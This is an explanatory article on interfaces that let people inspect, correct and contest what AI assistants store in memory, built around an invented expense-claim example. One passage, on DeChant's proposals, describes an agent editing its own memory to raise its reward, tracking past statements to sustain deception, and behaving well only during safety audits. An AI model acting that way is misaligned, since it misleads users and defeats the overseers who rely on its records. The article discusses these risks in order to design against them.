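# Interfaces for inspecting, correcting and challenging what an AI system remembers of past decisions

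## What an AI system stores, retrieves and shows to its users

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude keep notes about their users and about work the assistants have already done, and they use those notes when answering new requests. A note may hold a preference (this user eats no meat), a rule (run the tests before every commit) or an account of an earlier decision. A wrong or outdated note can distort answers for months, so developers have begun to build tools that let people read the notes, find out why the system retrieved one, ask about past decisions, correct or remove a note, and dispute a decision based on it. A single stored piece of information is a *memory item*. The *memory store* is the whole collection of items, summaries, files and past conversations that the system can draw on.

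### Why a language model starts with nothing

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its numerical parameters, and ordinary conversation does not change them. Any information the model needs about a particular person or job must therefore be in the *context*, the text that the surrounding software gives it when it produces an answer. Within a chat, the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the model seems to remember them. A new chat starts without those messages. Anthropic describes each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, as beginning with "a fresh context window" in the product's documentation.

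Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, illustrate the consequence with a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy. When the user asks for dinner ideas in the next session, an assistant with no stored memory suggests chicken. They argue that models with longer contexts only postpone the problem, because a history of weeks or months outgrows any limit, and the one remark about food may sit among thousands of words about programming. Mem0 is a commercial memory product, so its makers benefit if the problem looks serious, but the basic mechanism follows from how the models run.

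Conversations can also reach a model through training. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the user leaves the relevant setting on. Such training changes a later model for everybody, but it creates no entry that a person could look up, date or correct. The tools for inspecting memory deal with text and records kept outside the model.

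### An invented example

In this invented example, a company uses an AI assistant to check expense claims. On 2 March an employee, Ana, tells the assistant that the host of an event is paying for her flight, and the software saves this as item M-12: "The host paid for Ana's trip." On 14 March Ana claims 420 euros for her hotel. The assistant finds M-12, concludes that the host has already covered the hotel, and refuses the claim, although the host paid only for the flight. The company files the refusal as decision D-107. Later the software writes a summary of Ana's travel, S-3, based on M-12.

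The only error is the word "trip" in place of "flight". The search then found a relevant item, and the conclusion follows from that item, so such mistakes are hard to spot from the answer alone.

### The memory cycle

Memory in these systems is a loop in which software writes an item, stores it, retrieves it, uses it and updates it.

A language model often does the *writing*. Mem0 gives a model each new message, the message before it, a running summary of the conversation and the ten most recent messages, and prompts it to extract the facts worth keeping. Claude Code saves a note when the user asks for one. Otherwise, the model judges whether the information would help in a future conversation. M-12 was written this way, and Ana would not know to object to the new sentence unless the interface showed it to her.

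Once the item is written, the system stores it, ideally with its *provenance*: its source, its date, who or what wrote it, and which earlier items it builds on. Claude Code stamps its memory files with the time of writing, so that the person and the model can judge how current a fact is. A date alone would not have helped Ana. Someone reading M-12 needs a link back to her message of 2 March, because the item makes sense by itself and nothing appears to be missing.

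*Retrieval* selects items from the store and places them in the context. Some text is included with every request. To choose the rest, software commonly turns the request and each item into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and picks the items whose numbers are closest to the request's. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a request about a hotel bill for a March trip would lie close to M-12. Other systems let the model decide when to open a file or search old chats, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. *In Prospect and Retrospect* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts its retrieval according to which of the supplied items the model cites in its answers. With a method like that, the same request could bring up different items in April than in March even if nobody had changed the store.

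An item in *use* is more text for the model to read. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the model treats the loaded files as context, may not comply with them, and may follow either of two contradictory instructions. A developer who wants to block an action regardless of what the model produces has to write separate, ordinary code, which Anthropic calls a hook. A rule in memory therefore has less force than a rule in software, even when the wording is identical, and the interface may show both as plain sentences.

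The last step is the *update*. For each newly extracted fact, Mem0 fetches the ten most similar existing items and has a language model choose one of four operations: add the fact as a new item, extend an existing item, delete an item that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. Suppose Ana explains in April that the host paid only for her flight. The model might then delete M-12. That would help with her next claim, but anyone trying to understand D-107 would no longer find the item behind the refusal. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as links between people, places and things, and its update marks an outdated link as invalid but keeps it in the database. This design is clearly better for examining past decisions, although Chhikara and colleagues chose it to support reasoning about time.

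### The forms a store takes

The simplest form of memory is a list of saved items, such as ChatGPT's older *saved memories*. Each entry is stored separately from the chat it came from, so deleting the chat does not delete the entry. People who want to know exactly what the system holds tend to like lists. One contributor to an OpenAI forum thread, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, had used the entries as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the move away from them disruptive. However, Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that saved memories often became outdated, left the upkeep to users, and could contradict one another.

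OpenAI's remedy is a summary that a background process compiles from past chats and keeps current. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced the process, which the company began to roll out in June 2026. Users who have the option can still switch back to the list. A summary reads better than forty separate entries and probably contradicts itself less, but readers cannot see how it was pieced together. S-3 is a *derived item*, one that the system built from other items, and a paragraph about Ana's travel need not reveal which sentence came from M-12. These interfaces also change, so users should expect to relearn them. Anthropic, too, once gave Claude's users a single summary to view and edit. It has since moved them to a new memory design and, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, let them export the old contents until 9 September 2026.

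Searchable past chats keep the original words. Simon Willison, a software developer, asked Claude to list its tools and found one that searched earlier conversations by topic and another that fetched recent ones. He liked that each search appeared as a step in the chat, so users could see when the model was consulting earlier conversations. In Ana's case, a search could have turned up her message with the word "flight" in it. The search could also have missed the message, since old chats are long and mostly about something else.

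Coding agents tend to use files. In Claude Code, people write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the location of the file sets its *scope*, meaning where the instructions apply: across a whole organisation, to everything one person does, or to one project. The software loads the broadest instructions first and the most specific last, and it joins them together without letting one override another. Alongside these, the model keeps notes of its own, which Anthropic sorts into four kinds:

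- the user's role, expertise and preferences;
- corrections the user has made and approaches the user has confirmed;
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the model could not work out from the code or its history;
- pointers to information held elsewhere, such as an issue tracker.

Anthropic offers a similar arrangement to developers who build agents on its models. The model can create, read, change and delete files in a folder, which it checks before starting a task. Files are the easiest store to inspect, since anybody with access can open them in a text editor. But Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period and keeps memory files until a person or the model removes them, so a note may remain after the transcript that would have shown it to be wrong is gone.

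A *decision record* is a saved account of one decision: the request, the items retrieved, the actions taken, the output, and the versions of the model and rules in force at the time. The record for D-107 should contain Ana's claim, the refusal, and the wording of M-12 as it stood on 14 March, even if M-12 has since been changed or deleted. A note that "Ana's March hotel claim was refused" is not enough, because it omits the grounds for the refusal.

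### Stored, retrieved and influential

People who inspect an assistant's memory usually want to know why it gave a particular answer. They most often see what the system has stored, which may explain little about that answer.

Seeing an item in an AI system's memory store shows only that the system could use it. Claude Code, for example, starts each session by loading the first 200 lines of the index to its own notes, or the first 25 kilobytes if that comes sooner. If a correction is on line 230, a user who opens the file will find it, but the new session starts without it. More detailed notes are in separate files that the model opens only when it needs them.

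An AI system can retrieve an item that has no influence on its answer. M-12 was in the context on 14 March, but if the company also had a rule against hotel claims without an itemised receipt, and Ana had sent none, the assistant might have refused her even without M-12. An item is influential if the answer would have been different without it. A *removal test* checks this directly by running the same request with and without the item and comparing the answers. Reading the context is not enough, because the model may not use every sentence in it.

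An item can also influence an answer without being retrieved. For Ana's next claim, the system might retrieve S-3 but not M-12, and the mistake about the hotel would still reach the answer, labelled S-3 instead of M-12. Memory can also affect an answer indirectly. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT can use remembered details to word a web search, for instance by including a dietary preference in a search for restaurants. The recommendation then depends partly on which restaurants the search left out, and the user has no record of those.

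Existing displays show different parts of what a system stores and retrieves. ChatGPT's memory summary covers what the system has stored, though OpenAI warns that it is a high-level view that may leave details out. ChatGPT also shows a *sources panel* beneath some answers, which lists stored material said to have contributed to that answer. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes the summary as a complement to that panel, which makes sense because the panel covers only a single answer. OpenAI says the panel "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Claude Code separates storage from retrieval more sharply. The /memory command lists the memory files and opens them for editing, /context shows which files the current session has loaded, and a logging hook can record which instruction files entered the context, when, and why.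 Together, /context and the hook give a good account of retrieval for those files, but they don't show whether any of the files changed what the model did.

### Four actions and the people who need them

People interact with an assistant's memory in four ways. *Viewing* means reading what the store contains. *Querying* means asking about an earlier decision and getting an answer based on the records. *Editing* means adding, correcting, deleting or restricting an item. *Challenging* means disputing a decision in a way that obliges someone to review it and reply, which lawyers and designers call *contestation*.

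Editing and challenging solve different problems, though they are easy to confuse, and Ana needs both. Correcting M-12 may allow her next claim to go through, but D-107 would still stand and she would still be 420 euros short. If she successfully challenges D-107, she gets the money, but M-12 and S-3 remain in the store and may cause her claim in May to fail. A company could easily offer only one of the two and believe it had dealt with the matter.

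Not everyone needs the same access, either.

| Person | In the invented case | Typical question | Actions needed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday user | Ana, as she files a claim | What does the assistant hold about my trip? | View, edit |
| Professional operator | The finance officer who runs the assistant | Which other claims did M-12 affect? | Query, edit |
| Person affected by a decision | Ana, after the refusal | Who will look at this again? | Query, challenge |
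| Auditor | A reviewer who samples the March refusals | What did the store contain on 14 March? | View, query |

Ana fills two of the rows, but in practice these are often different people. For example, a job applicant whom a recruiter's assistant has ranked low may have no account with the system, and so can't use controls built for users. The auditor should not be able to edit the store, because a reviewer who can alter it can no longer vouch for what it contained. Operators who are allowed to edit other people's items need some limit on what they see, because a store about expenses can easily pick up facts about health or family.

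### Origins

The idea that people should be able to read and dispute what a program holds about them predates language models. It took shape in the 1990s, in good part through work on tutoring software, which keeps a *student model*, an estimate of what a learner knows and gets wrong, and chooses exercises to match. Kay (1994), in *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling*, described viewing tools that helped people make sure such models of them were correct, and used the toolkit to build coaches for a text editor and an adviser on films. In *Mr Collins*, by Bull, Pain and Brna (1995), language learners and the program built the student model together, partly for accuracy and partly because arguing about their own knowledge helps learners reflect on it. Mr Collins stored both the program's inferences about the learner and the learner's own confidence. Bull (2016), in *Negotiated learner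 modelling to maintain today's learner models*, recounts that where the two differed, either side could challenge the other, offer evidence, request an explanation or suggest a compromise. If they still disagreed, the system kept and displayed both versions. An expenses assistant built this way would show "the host paid for the trip" beside Ana's "the host paid for the flight only". Bull contrasts this arrangement with models that learners edit directly and with models that they can try to change by answering extra questions, while the system makes the final decision. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, extended the idea beyond the classroom under the name *scrutable* user models. Her strongest reason was that users should feel in control, which is a weaker aim than giving them control. In her example, Jane reads a personalised newspaper and wonders why it has selected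 a story about a children's film. She should be able to see both the interest that the system has attributed to her and the evidence for it, such as her past ratings of similar films.

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design for language-model agents. It addresses a familiar breakdown in which a long chat outgrows the context, the software drops or condenses part of it out of sight, and the user carries on as if the model still had everything. The interface, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, turns each piece of the conversation into an object on a canvas. The user can rewrite an object, delete it, add a new one, or drag it to another position, since the order of the context affects how well a model uses it. Hiding an object greys it out and withholds it from the model without deleting it. The user can also select several objects for the model to merge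 into a summary, and clicking the summary brings back the original exchange, which is the link that S-3 would need. Dragging an object into a second conversation shares it with another agent and keeps a reference to where it came from. Huang and colleagues wanted the screen to show users the same context the model receives. This is achievable with a few short chats, because nearly everything the system stores can also go into the context, but not with a store that has grown over years. The paper presents the interface as a design probe and leaves user studies to future work, so it gives no evidence that the interface helps.

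## Record each decision so that it can be examined later

An interface can display only what the software saved. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) argues that people need an accurate history of what an agent did before they can explain why it did it.

The software has to save the grounds for each decision when the assistant makes it. If Ana asked in April why the assistant refused her claim in March, it would probably give a fluent answer, but it would base that answer on whatever was in its context in April. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes asking a model for a rationale afterwards from preserving what the system used when it chose.

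### The decision record

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping references to the inputs, the selected action, any rejected alternatives that the system represented, and the version of the rule or model that made the choice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the policy clauses behind the decision, so that rule writers can trace a contested decision to the clause that produced it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) also requires a named reviewer and a rationale for each later human intervention. Here are the combined fields, filled in for D-107.

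| Field | Entry for D-107 |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | D-107, 14 March, 11:20 |
| Parties | Ana, claimant; the assistant, acting for the finance department |
| Request | Hotel claim for 420 euros, in Ana's words, with attachments |
| Items retrieved | M-12, version 1: "The host paid for Ana's trip." |
| Full context | The complete text that the model received, in order |
| Rule applied | Expenses policy, clause 4: no payment for costs a host has covered |
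| Versions | Model, prompt, search software, policy, record format |
| Output | The model's raw response |
| Action | Claim marked as refused; refusal sent to Ana |
| Alternatives | None recorded; the system produced a single answer |
| Stated reason | "The host has already covered this cost" (written by the model) |
| Gaps | Nothing withheld; the model's internal computation not captured |
| Review | Empty on 14 March; later entries give the reviewer, time, change and reason |

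The line for retrieved items includes the wording and version of M-12 because, after a correction, a link alone would lead to a sentence that the assistant never read. The record also includes the full context, since a list of items omits their order and the instructions around them, and without the complete text nobody could run a removal test on D-107 later. Saving all this is feasible. The simulation of AI adoption behind *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) stored the complete prompt, the raw response and the final action for each of 179,926 high-level decisions. Storing the raw response separately from the action helps with diagnosis, because the simulator could adjust the model's proposal before carrying it out.

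The record should label the stated reason as an interpretation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that when software stores observations and interpretations in one generic message field, later readers mistake the interpretations for observations. It also recommends recording whether a policy withheld missing evidence or the system never captured it. Otherwise, an auditor who finds no receipt cannot tell whether Ana never sent one or a privacy filter removed it.

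*Brain API* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much a fuller record helps an auditor. Brain API is software that chooses among permitted actions on an agent's behalf. Its designers compared its decision records with the logs of an ordinary admission controller, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. They posed six questions that an auditor might ask, and could answer all six from the decision records alone but only two from the logs alone. However, the designers chose the questions, and two of them concern alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. An auditor could also check that Brain API chose the highest-ranked candidate that passed the policy. D-107 can't be checked this way, because a language model made the decision by reading a sentence and drawing a conclusion. Rerunning the model on the saved context would show only whether it tends to refuse again.

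When a fact changes, people also need to find the decisions that relied on it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends indexing each decision's dependencies when the system makes the decision, so that new information can be linked to the decision while there is still time to revise it. When someone corrects M-12, the index leads to D-107 and any other claim that used M-12, but not to decisions whose dependence on M-12 the software failed to record. The paper's tests used synthetic streams of decisions, so they don't show how many dependencies a real assistant would miss.

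### The memory item

A memory item needs fields of its own. Suppose Ana corrects M-12 on 20 March.

| Field | M-12, version 1 | M-12, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The host paid for Ana's trip. | The host paid for Ana's flight only. |
| Source | Ana's message of 2 March | Ana's correction of 20 March |
| Author | The model that extracts facts | Ana |
| Scope | Claims for Ana's March trip | Claims for Ana's March trip |
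| Stored | 2 March, 10:05 | 20 March, 09:30 |
| Withdrawn | 20 March, 09:30 | Blank |
| True from | 2 March | 2 March |
| True until | Blank | Blank |
| Parent items | None | None |

In version 1, the source and the author differ from each other because Ana sent the message but a model wrote the sentence. A single field reading "from Ana" would make the word "trip" look like her mistake. Summary S-3, which the software wrote on 16 March, still contains that mistake. Its parent field would list version 1 of M-12, so a search for that version's descendants would find the summary.

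Software can also check an item against its source when writing it. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents in which a model proposes facts and fixed rules decide how to handle them. The software discards a proposed value unless the same words appear in the message cited as its source. If Ana wrote only "flight", a proposal with the value "trip" would fail. The check would still accept a value taken from a negated sentence, such as "the host is not paying for the trip".

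LEDGER also ranks sources, with user messages, tool results and code changes first, then documents, then the assistant's own messages, which can never set a value. If a lower-ranked source contradicts the current value, the software records the contradiction as a dispute, which it keeps for audit but never retrieves. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a newer and correct document therefore cannot override an older statement by the user. That ranking may suit programmers describing their own systems, but a company checking expenses is unlikely to trust a claimant's word over the host's invoice.

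### Two clocks

M-12 has two pairs of dates because a fact can be true during one period and in the store during another. Database designers call the first period *valid time*, the second *transaction time*, and a store that tracks both *bitemporal*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that tracking both separates a fact that stopped being true from a claim that was always false. In Ana's case, if the host had really promised to pay for the whole trip and backed out on 20 March, the refusal on 14 March would have been correct on the facts of that day. But the host never paid for the hotel, so the refusal was wrong from the start.

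Now suppose an auditor asks in April, "What did the system hold about Ana on 14 March?" Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, give a filter that answers such questions. For a time *t*, the software keeps a version if:

stored ≤ *t*, and (withdrawn is blank, or withdrawn > *t*)

The assistant decided at 11:20 on 14 March, so the auditor sets *t* to that time. Version 1 of M-12 passes the test because it was in the store from 2 March to 20 March. Version 2 fails because it entered on 20 March, and S-3 fails because it did not exist until 16 March. The auditor gets "The host paid for Ana's trip", the sentence that the assistant read. To find out what was true on 14 March, the auditor also applies the test to the "true from" and "true until" dates, and can use a different time for these than for the store dates.

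| Question | Storage date | Truth date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system hold on 14 March about that day? | 14 March | 14 March | The host paid for the trip |
| What does it hold now about 14 March? | Today | 14 March | The host paid for the flight only |

A system that records only one date for each value can't show both what it had stored on a given day and what was true that day. LEDGER dates each value from the message that states it, so its history would show the host paying for the whole trip until 20 March, which matches what was stored but not the actual arrangement. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that LEDGER dates a change reported as "we migrated last Tuesday" to the day of the message.

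Fields for both clocks help only if the software fills them in correctly. Niksarli and Baheti let the calling program supply the date from which a fact is true, and it typically supplies the date of the conversation. Version 2 would then count as true only from 20 March, and a search for what was true on 14 March would return nothing. Their agent's search tool for past states filters by valid time alone, although their own example, "what did I tell you about my diet last spring?", depends on when the user said something. In their evaluation, time-filtered search found the answer to three of eight questions about dates, while ordinary search found five. The time-filtered search fetched the 100 closest matches from the whole history, then discarded those from the wrong period. Eight questions are too few to prove much, but an auditor's tool can avoid this problem by filtering on dates before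 it ranks by similarity.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service. Like the second version of Mem0, Zep stores facts as links in a network, which its makers call a *temporal knowledge graph*. Each link has four timestamps on two timelines: when the system created and expired the link, and when the fact became true and stopped being true. Zep also keeps the original messages and connects each one, in both directions, to the facts extracted from it. It uses the message's date to interpret phrases such as "two weeks ago".

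When a new fact arrives in Zep, a language model compares it with related facts. If two of them contradict each other over the same period, Zep ends the older fact when the newer one became true. If the model dates the flight-only arrangement to 2 March, M-12 will end on the day it began, as if it had never been true. If the model instead dates the arrangement to Ana's message of 20 March, the graph will show the host paying for the whole trip on 14 March, and the refusal will look justified.

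The correction also changes a date on the old link, so a later search for links marked as true on 14 March would miss M-12, even though the assistant had used it. The auditor would have to search by creation and expiry dates alone. It is safer to close the old version, leave its other dates unchanged and write a new version beside it. Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on answering questions from long conversations, and left the links between messages and facts for future work. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), which proposes a competing design, criticizes Zep for ignoring time during retrieval.

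### Overwriting, versioning and appending

Overwriting M-12 is the simplest way to correct it and keeps the store small, but it also erases the wrong sentence that the assistant relied on in D-107. If D-107 contains only a link to M-12, a reviewer who opens it later will see a refusal beside a note saying that the host paid for the flight only. The reviewer will probably conclude that the assistant misread a correct note, and the company may spend a week fixing the wrong part of the system.

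Versioning keeps the old wording and marks the new wording as current, which makes the two-clock query possible. But the old versions are usually in the same database as the current one, where a user or program with enough access can delete them.

An *append-only log* goes further, because software may add records at the end but may not change earlier ones. The correction of 20 March becomes a new record, and the old one stays as it was. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a working log of this kind, a text file with one record per line. The software never rewrites, condenses or deletes records in the file. The log was used in an experiment on agents, and some of its shortcuts would be faults in an audit log. If the call to the embedding service fails, the software drops the record. The log also keeps the order of records but not their times, so it could show that D-107 came before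 the correction but could not be used to answer a question about 14 March.

Anyone who can edit the file can still break the rule. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) makes such tampering detectable with a chain of *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from text:

hᵢ = H(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the content of decision *i*, H is the function that computes fingerprints, and the double bar joins the content to the previous decision's fingerprint. A change to D-107 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the system periodically publishes a fingerprint of the records on a public blockchain, where the log's owner cannot quietly replace it. The published fingerprint can show that nobody has altered D-107 since publication, but not that the record was true in the first place.

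### Who may change what

Ana must be able to correct M-12, or her next claim will fail. The person who judges her challenge must be able to read M-12 as it stood on 14 March. The company can meet both needs with two stores. Each correction changes the live memory, which the assistant reads, and adds an entry to a separate log, which nobody edits.

OpenAI's *Building Reliable Agents with Memory and Compaction* similarly separates working habits from findings in a worked example about a compliance investigation. The agent's memory carries habits, such as keeping superseded assumptions visible, from one investigation to the next. The findings go into a memo with citations, which a person reviews. The guide advises developers to keep cited facts in such documents and not only in the shortened conversation that the agent carries forward.

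DeChant proposes four principles for *episodic memory*, meaning an agent's records of particular events that it took part in:

- people can interpret the memories;
- users can add and delete them;
- the memories come in a form that users can detach from the rest of the system;
- the agent cannot edit them.

DeChant concedes some tension between letting users change memories and keeping them intact. He wants to stop agents from altering their own memories because an agent rewarded for performance that it reports from memory could raise its reward by changing the memory. Common designs already allow such changes. Mem0 has a language model decide which items to delete, and Claude's models can change and delete their own memory files. DeChant also wants users to have complete control over what an agent retains. That makes sense for a household robot and its owner, but in D-107 the "user" could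 be the company, which could then delete the evidence against itself. His rule for users fits the live memory, but nobody should be able to change or delete entries in the decision log except through a documented procedure for erasure.

The log should also be kept from the agent because it could help the agent deceive people. DeChant argues that an agent with a good record of its past could keep a deception going by tracking what it has told people, or could learn when safety audits happen and behave well only then. He argues mostly from what memory makes possible, but he does cite one simulation in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is only roughly comparable to months of records, but withholding the log does little to hinder the assistant, which can check expenses without it.

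### What summaries lose

Software summarises long histories to fit the context, and often summarises the result again. Each pass silently drops details that come up rarely, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls *summarization drift*. In its illustration, a history of 350 turns is summarised at least three times, a constraint is lost, and the agent calls the production database. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar loss of unusual events and exceptions. Disputes tend to be about exceptions, and a summariser tends to shorten sentences that record them, such as "The host paid, but only for the flight."

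Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested repeated rewriting in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They took 19 grid puzzles in the style of the ARC-AGI benchmark, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles and revised the lessons after each one. After repeated rounds, with the lessons in its context, it solved only about 54 per cent of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, so the solutions themselves did not cause the drop. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting could remove the conditions under which a lesson applied, as happened when "flight" became "trip". When a newer model, GPT-5.5, managed its own memory on a longer series of puzzles, its accuracy rose from 78 to 80 per cent and then fell to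 68. The experiments measured puzzle-solving, so they don't show how often a summary would mislead an auditor, but they show that repeated editing can make a summary faulty even when its source material is correct.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compression, distinguishes reversible compression, which keeps the originals, from irreversible compression. It recommends keeping raw episodes in cheap storage beneath the summaries. These records also make it possible to measure drift, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as the distance between the embeddings of the current memory and a true reference record. Nobody can compute that distance after discarding the reference. In Ana's case, S-3 must link to M-12, and M-12 to her message of 2 March, for as long as anyone may need to dispute a decision based on them.

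### A record of forgetting

No store keeps everything, and a missing item can look suspicious. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, describes MaRS, the Memory-Aware Retention Schema, which records why each item left. An item in MaRS has its content, a type, a creation time, a provenance field, a sensitivity between 0 and 1, and a cost that roughly reflects its length. When the store exceeds its budget, the software scores the items:

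score = (estimated usefulness − λ × sensitivity) / cost

The setting λ determines how heavily privacy counts, and items with low scores are the first candidates for removal. Whenever the software inserts, reads, summarises or removes an item, it writes an audit entry with the operation, the policy and its settings, the values behind the score, and a readable reason such as "evicted due to low density and high sensitivity", where density is the score. If M-12 disappeared in June, the finance officer could see that the software had removed it to save space and that Ana had not deleted it. A reason computed from the score is better evidence than one a model writes afterwards. However, MaRS can make borderline removals partly at random to protect privacy, so the score only partly explains them.

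MaRS links each summary to its sources with a *derivesFrom* relation. A rule called *provenance closure* forbids keeping a summary without the items it depends on, so the store could not keep S-3 after deleting M-12. This rule is hard to reconcile with another feature, which replaces groups of episodes with a shorter summary to free space. Space is freed only if the episodes are removed, and then an auditor can't read the text that the links point to. Moving the episodes to an archive outside the agent's budget would solve this but require more storage. Alqithami evaluated MaRS in 300 simulation runs that measured the agents' coherence, recall, privacy and cost, so it is still unclear whether people can use the audit entries.

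### What the record costs

Storage is the smaller problem for text. If each expense decision takes 50 kilobytes, a thousand claims a month add 50 megabytes. Coding agents need much more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping tool outputs and snapshots of whole code repositories.

Privacy is a harder problem because D-107 contains Ana's request, a copy of M-12 and everything else in the context, which might include an unrelated item about her health. The log can therefore hold more about her than the live memory does, and for longer. Some organisations avoid this problem by keeping nothing. OpenAI's worked example turns off detailed logging by default because some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, and those customers will have little to examine when someone disputes a decision.

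Ana may also ask the company to erase data that it may be legally required to keep. An append-only log makes erasure difficult. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* lets software redact a field only before it seals the record. The company can instead keep personal text in a separate store and put only references and fingerprints in the log, so that it can delete the text without breaking the chain. LEDGER deletes the value but leaves a *tombstone*, a marker that the fact existed and that someone had it deleted. Islam and colleagues note that this deletion still does not reach earlier snapshots, cached responses or run logs. In Niksarli and Baheti's store, the delete command only fills in end dates and removes no text, so a button labelled "Delete" would mislead users.

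Erasure can also hurt the person who asks for it. If the company erases the text of M-12 everywhere, a reviewer can still confirm that D-107 relied on a deleted item but can no longer tell whether the item was wrong. Before Ana confirms the deletion, the interface should warn her that it may destroy the best evidence for her claim to the 420 euros.

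## Show users what is stored

To correct M-12, Ana has to know that the assistant keeps notes about her, find the screen that displays them, and recognise the wrong sentence. Interview studies suggest that many people never reach the screen because they do not know the notes exist.

### What users assume

OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, and most early users did not notice it. For *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people recruited on a Chinese campus, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. The paper is dated 2023, but the interviewers worked from OpenAI's announcement of the feature, so the interviews date from 2024. Twenty-eight participants did not know that such products used memory, 30 were unaware of any notification when the software added something, and only five understood long-term memory. In the next sentence, Zhang and colleagues describe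 the same 28 people as aware of memory, apparently by mistake, since they write in the introduction that most participants were unaware. The feature was new then, so the figures are a starting point and do not describe users in 2026.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 users aged 19 to 27 how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. RAG, or *retrieval-augmented generation*, means answering with retrieved items. The users' answers fell into four *mental models*, or people's own explanations of how a system works.

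Some participants believed that memory lasted only as long as one chat. When the model kept following a flawed instruction, they might open a new chat to get rid of it. A new chat clears the context, but M-12 would still be in the store, and someone who thinks everything was deleted has no reason to look for a memory screen.

Others thought that OpenAI fed their conversations into the model's training data. They feared that private information might reach other users and could never be removed. They were partly right about the training, since OpenAI may train on personal chats, but the memory store works without it.

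Participants with technical experience often pictured software that sorts and selects information. One described the model extracting the points worth remembering and storing them in a separate "memory", which is close to what Mem0 does. Another thought the software added all earlier text to each new question, which is true within a chat but not across chats.

The last group said they did not know. It included an AI researcher who had never used the feature, so technical knowledge alone does not give people an accurate understanding.

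Zhang and colleagues do not count how many people held each view, and some participants expressed more than one. The sample was also young and highly educated. Still, based on the interviews, a memory screen could open with plain text such as "These notes carry over into new chats. A separate setting controls whether we train on them." People who believe that memory ends with the chat won't open that screen, so they need to see the notice in the chat.

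### When developers look

Developers who use coding agents can often open the memory as an ordinary file. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 such developers before designing a memory tool for them. Each participant supplied the conversation logs and configuration files from a recent project and went through them with a researcher, so the findings draw on real files as well as recollection.

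Eleven of the 12 participants rarely read their instruction files in full once the files had grown, and they could not confirm which rules the agent followed. Nobody maintained the memory continuously, and ten typically checked it only when a result was wrong. One participant opened the memory list of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of past runs. Reading that list would take about an hour, assuming 15 words a line and 250 words a minute.

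All 12 nevertheless wanted to view and edit the memory the agent was using. I​t is hard to know how much weight to give this, since none of them maintained the files they could already edit. They may have avoided those files because they were badly organised, and a better display would then help. They may also have had other work to do. A designer should assume both are true and build for someone who already has a particular error in mind.

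If Ana opens the screen because of the refused hotel claim, she will probably type "hotel" into the search box. A search for that exact word would miss M-12, which reads "The host paid for Ana's trip." The assistant found M-12 by comparing meanings, so the search box should use the same method. Ana should also be able to sort by date to see what the software added just before the refusal.

Checking memory after a failure works only when someone notices the failure. If M-12 had led the assistant to approve a claim it should have refused, Ana would have had no reason to look. The company needs someone like the auditor to sample the stored memories, because users cannot be expected to find errors that work in their favour or leave no visible trace.

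As a shortcut, seven of the developers asked the agent to repeat what it remembered. This takes a few seconds, but they had no independent way to check whether the reply was complete.

### Four forms of display

Designers have mostly used an item list, a prose summary, an editable file or a board that groups items by scope.

| Form | What it reveals | What it hides | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
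| Item list | The exact wording of each item | Links between items, and anything stored outside the list | Grows with every item |
| Prose summary | The main themes | Original wording, sources and omitted details | About a minute |
| Editable file | The full text, in order | Which lines the model used, and often who wrote them | High for a long file, though any text editor can search it |
| Board grouped by scope | Where each item applies | Details inside each card until someone opens it | Moderate, plus the time to learn the tool |

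A short item list would suit Ana because she would see the word "trip" and could object to it. In a list of 300 items, she might miss it, and the list would not show that S-3 repeats the mistake.

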